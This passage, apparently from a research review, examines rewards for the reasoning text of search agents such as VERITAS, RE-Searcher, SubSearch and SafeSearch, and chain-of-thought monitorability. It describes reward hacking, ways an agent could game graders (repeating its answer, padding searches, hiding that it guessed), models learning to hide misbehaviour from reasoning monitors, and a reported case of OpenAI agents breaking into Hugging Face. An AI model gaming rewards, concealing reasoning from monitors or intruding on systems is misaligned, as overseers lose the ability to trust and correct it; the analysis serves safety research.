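| With Information-Think | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.842 | 0.869 |
| With Think-Answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| With both | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
| With Information-Think from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 | – | – |

With the Information-Think reward, exact match rose on all seven datasets. Three further runs with different random seeds averaged 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, so the gain probably wasn't due to chance.

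The results on individual datasets don't fit well with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that better reasoning leads to more accurate answers. On Natural Questions, the Information-Think score rose from 0.762 to 0.933, but exact match rose only from 0.482 to 0.486. On 2Wiki, whose questions require several facts, the Information-Think score rose only from 0.349 to 0.354, yet exact match rose from 0.381 to 0.423, the largest gain on any dataset. The reward may have improved accuracy in a way the Information-Think score doesn't measure.

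The paper also reports that Think-Search, which measures how often the queries follow from the thoughts, improved without being rewarded. This is true of the two versions with a Think-Answer reward. With the Information-Think reward alone, the average barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.842, and on the four datasets whose questions need several facts it fell from 0.807 to 0.796. The score rose by about 0.05 on TriviaQA and PopQA but dropped from 0.950 to 0.855 on Natural Questions.

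### Did the text improve, or only its score?

Zhou and colleagues measured the rise from 0.608 to 0.697 with the same reward model they used to train the agent. They argue that they avoided circularity by using a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for their audit, but that audit covered only existing agents, not the ones they trained. The human check doesn't cover the trained agents either, because its 100 examples came from Search-R1, before any agent had trained against the reward model.

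The reward model disagreed with the human on 9 of those 100 examples, and the average score rose by 8.9 points. Much of that gain could come from training the agent towards the kinds of thought that the reward model wrongly accepts. People could test this by rating thoughts from both agents without knowing which agent wrote them. If their ratings rose about as much as the reward model's score, that would show that the text had improved.

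With the early reward, the agent scored 0.766 for the text and 0.433 for exact match, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. They think the agent optimized the text score before it had explored enough ways to search. That may be right, but the agent was still as accurate as one trained on answers alone. It only missed the accuracy gain that the late reward brought.

An agent that really used its search results more would also get a higher text score, so a high score isn't evidence of hacking. On 2Wiki, the early reward gave a higher text score than the late reward (0.595 vs. 0.354) and a slightly higher exact match (0.429 vs. 0.423). Without an independent reading of the agent's thoughts, we can't tell whether the early reward improved the text or only made it suit the reward model better.

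### Rewarding goals, smaller questions and safe queries

*RE-Searcher* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent state a goal for each search and then judge whether the results met it. *SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke) rewards the agent for splitting a question into useful smaller ones. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) rewards safe queries and penalizes unsafe ones.

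| Design | What the extra reward scores | Scorer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Searcher | The agent's verdict on whether the results met its goal | GPT-4o-mini | Whether the query fits the goal |
| SubSearch | How closely the queries match the question and the documents | An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers | The reasoning text |
| SafeSearch | Whether each query is safe | GPT-OSS-20B | The reasoning text |

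#### RE-Searcher

Fu and colleagues found that adding, removing or replacing a single word in a query often changed the search results a great deal, and they wanted agents to cope better with such differences. They first taught their agent the required format using about 1,000 example runs written with GPT-4o. They then trained it with GRPO, adding a reward of 0.1 each time it correctly judged its own search results to the rewards for answer and format.

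The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.449 on exact match, compared with 0.385 for Search-R1 starting from the same instruction-trained model. The answer reward alone didn't teach the agent to judge its results accurately. Without the reward for verdicts, the verdict score stayed near 0.5 throughout training, and exact match on one set, Bamboogle, was 0.411 instead of 0.480.

GPT-4o-mini is given only the goal, the results and the verdict, so the reward doesn't ensure that the stated goal tells a reader what the search was for. An agent could state that it wants Steven Spielberg's birthplace, search for a list of his films, and still get the full 0.1 by correctly reporting that the results didn't meet the goal. The rewards also add up over the searches in a run, so extra searches with easy goals could raise the total.

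The order of the text also matters. The prompt's layout puts the query before the goal. A language model writes from left to right, so the goal can't have influenced the query it follows, although an earlier thought may have shaped both, and an unmet goal can influence the next query. Putting the goal first would at least allow it to guide the search.

Fu and colleagues changed a word in each agent's first query and counted how many correct answers became wrong. RE-Searcher lost fewer correct answers than Search-R1, which suggests that it recovers better from a poor search. To test whether RE-Searcher's goals guide its searches, they would have to change a goal instead and see what the agent searches for next.

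#### SubSearch

SubSearch needs no judge and no examples of good reasoning. Its reward is

r = EM + w · (1 − EM) · ½ · (answerability + decomposition) + format reward

Answerability is the average similarity between a query and the top three documents retrieved for it. Decomposition is high when the smaller questions together resemble the original and differ from one another. The weight w falls as the agent gets more questions right. Because of the factor (1 − EM), answerability and decomposition count only in runs with a wrong answer.

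With a 3-billion-parameter base model, SubSearch averaged 0.367 on exact match across seven datasets. Search-R1 averaged 0.312, and a version instructed to split questions but trained without the extra rewards averaged 0.322. SubSearch did less well when it started from an instruction-trained model, averaging 0.303. Petcu and colleagues also found that rewarding the queries helped on HotpotQA but reduced accuracy on Natural Questions, where most questions don't need splitting.

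The paper describes its method as rewarding intermediate reasoning, but the formula scores only the queries and their results, so the agent's reasoning can differ from its next search without affecting the reward. This happens in one of the paper's successful examples, which asks whether China CITIC Bank or UniCredit has more branches. The agent writes that it first needs information about China CITIC Bank, but then searches for the number of UniCredit branches. It looks up China CITIC Bank next and answers correctly.

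The mismatch did no harm because the agent needed both numbers anyway. The two extra terms were multiplied by zero because the answer was correct. Even if it had been wrong, they would not have depended on the thought.

#### SafeSearch

Zhan and colleagues studied harmful requests, which search agents often answered when the same models without search refused. They trained the agent on a mix of these requests and ordinary questions, rewarding safe and helpful final outputs as well as each safe query. After scaling, the reward for the first query in a run was 0.005 if GPT-OSS-20B labeled it safe and −0.0175 if it labeled it unsafe. An unsafe final output received −0.75. The query reward was small, but the training program applied it at the end of the query rather than at the end of the run, so it gave more direct feedback on the search.

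The table shows results, in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter agent. The first two columns are for StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and the last column shows exact-match accuracy on ordinary TriviaQA questions.

| Training | Harmful outputs | Outputs with a search | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 36.3 | 68.6 | 54.9 |
| SafeSearch without the query reward | 9.5 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
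| SafeSearch | 3.3 | 4.9 | 54.9 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding safe final outputs. The query reward reduced harmful outputs further, but the agent also searched much less often on these requests, so the change isn't only in how it worded its queries. Without the safety training, blocking unsafe queries lowered the share of harmful outputs only from 36.3% to 31.1%.

The wording does change in one example, where a user asked for the most effective methods of discrimination. The agent trained without the query reward searched for "common methods of discrimination", and the SafeSearch agent searched for "effective methods to combat discrimination". The SafeSearch agent explained the change in its thought before the query, where it wrote that it wouldn't answer the question as asked and would suggest a more constructive direction. Someone who read only the SafeSearch query would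 misunderstand what the user wanted.

This thought is informative, but the agent would have earned the same query reward if it had written the same safe query after an empty thought. Zhan and colleagues measured safety, helpfulness and accuracy, but not whether the thoughts explain the queries.

### Should developers reward the reasoning text?

The reason to reward the text is that it tends to lose its content when training doesn't reward it. DeepRetrieval's thoughts became shorter, and one version of Search-R1 mostly stopped mentioning what it had found. RE-Searcher's verdicts were about as accurate as chance until Fu and colleagues rewarded accurate ones. Zhou and colleagues argue that users need the reasoning in order to follow how an agent breaks up a question and reaches its answer. Their results suggest that a small, late reward for the text needn't reduce accuracy.

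The case against training on a grader's verdicts is that the model learns to satisfy the grader, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. If a grader penalizes thoughts that reveal misbehaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by leaving those thoughts out. Leaving them out may be easier to learn, and people reading the model's reasoning would then see no sign of the misbehaviour.

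OpenAI has adopted this position in its guidelines for reinforcement learning, which it published on September 29, 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports that the guidelines advise developers to keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning. OpenAI relies on that reasoning to detect misconduct. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a concern among researchers that changes in training could make the reasoning less useful for this purpose.

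OpenAI's experience suggests that the damage isn't automatic. The company accidentally let graders see the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that the models' reasoning was still useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with its analysis. But a grader that can see the reasoning may give it little weight, so this is weaker evidence about rewards aimed at the text itself.

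VERITAS tests only part of this disagreement. Its agent answers trivia questions and has little misconduct to hide, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding the text would teach a model to hide misconduct. The reward also compares the agent's thought with documents the agent didn't write, so it should be harder to earn with a pleasant style alone.

Even so, an agent trained with this reward could leave out how it reached its answer. Suppose it remembers that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati and puts the city in its query. If the results confirm this, it can write "The results show that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati". This thought should pass because it is true and uses the evidence, but it omits that the agent had the city in mind before it searched. Admitting this would not increase the agent's reward.

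An agent can likewise satisfy the Think-Answer reward by writing its answer twice, whatever led to that answer.

Developers can also measure how informative the text is without training on the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating how well monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before release. The developer of a search agent could similarly choose the version with the clearest reasoning from several that are equally accurate. Choosing among a few versions puts far less pressure on the text than thousands of training updates do, though repeatedly choosing by the same score would still favour text that suits the grader.

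### Cheaper ways to keep the text useful

Rewarding the text increases the compute needed for training. Zhou and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs, and their reward model was twice the size of the agent. Each training step in RE-Searcher produces 512 runs. If the agent searches twice per run, GPT-4o-mini must judge more than a thousand verdicts per step.

**A stronger KL penalty** does not require a judge. RE-Searcher and SubSearch used a weight of 0.001, as Search-R1 did, and SafeSearch used 0.01 to stabilize training. These weights may be too low to keep queries clearly worded. In the earlier example, where a garbled query earns 0.05 more than a clear one, the weight would in theory have to be about 0.022 to keep the clear query 100 times more likely than the garbled one.

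That could hurt retrieval substantially, because even a weight of 0.01 lowered QUESTER's average retrieval score. The comparison is rough because the systems use different rewards.

**A fluency reward** could use a separate language model to score how ordinary the text is. That model would have to stay fixed during training, unlike the model used for STORM's likelihood term. But the reward would penalize useful Boolean queries and keyword lists that a specialist can read easily.

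**A separate statement of purpose** avoids the conflict between writing for readers and writing for search engines. Alongside a keyword query about bronchioles, the agent could write "Find out what type of tissue bronchioles are made of". The program would send only the keywords to the retriever, so the sentence would add a few words per search without affecting the ranking. RE-Searcher's agent writes similar goals, and its results show that an agent can do this and still answer well.

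The statement can itself be unfaithful if it describes what the user wanted instead of what the query does. DeepRetrieval's desmopressin query could carry the note "Find trials on reducing blood transfusions during surgery", although the query probably finds trials of the drug for any purpose. The note "Find the longest-serving Supreme Court justice" would be just as misleading beside a query that already contains "Anthony Kennedy".

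Researchers could test whether such statements are informative by showing people one statement and four queries on the same topic and asking which query belongs to it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

A simple program could help people spot guessed answers by listing every word in a query that appeared in neither the user's question nor earlier search results. For "Steven Spielberg Cincinnati Ohio" in the *Jaws* example, it would list "Cincinnati" and "Ohio". It would also list harmless synonyms, so a person would still have to decide which words were guesses. But the list doesn't depend on the agent's account of its search, and as long as developers don't use it as a reward, it gives the agent no reason to change what it writes.
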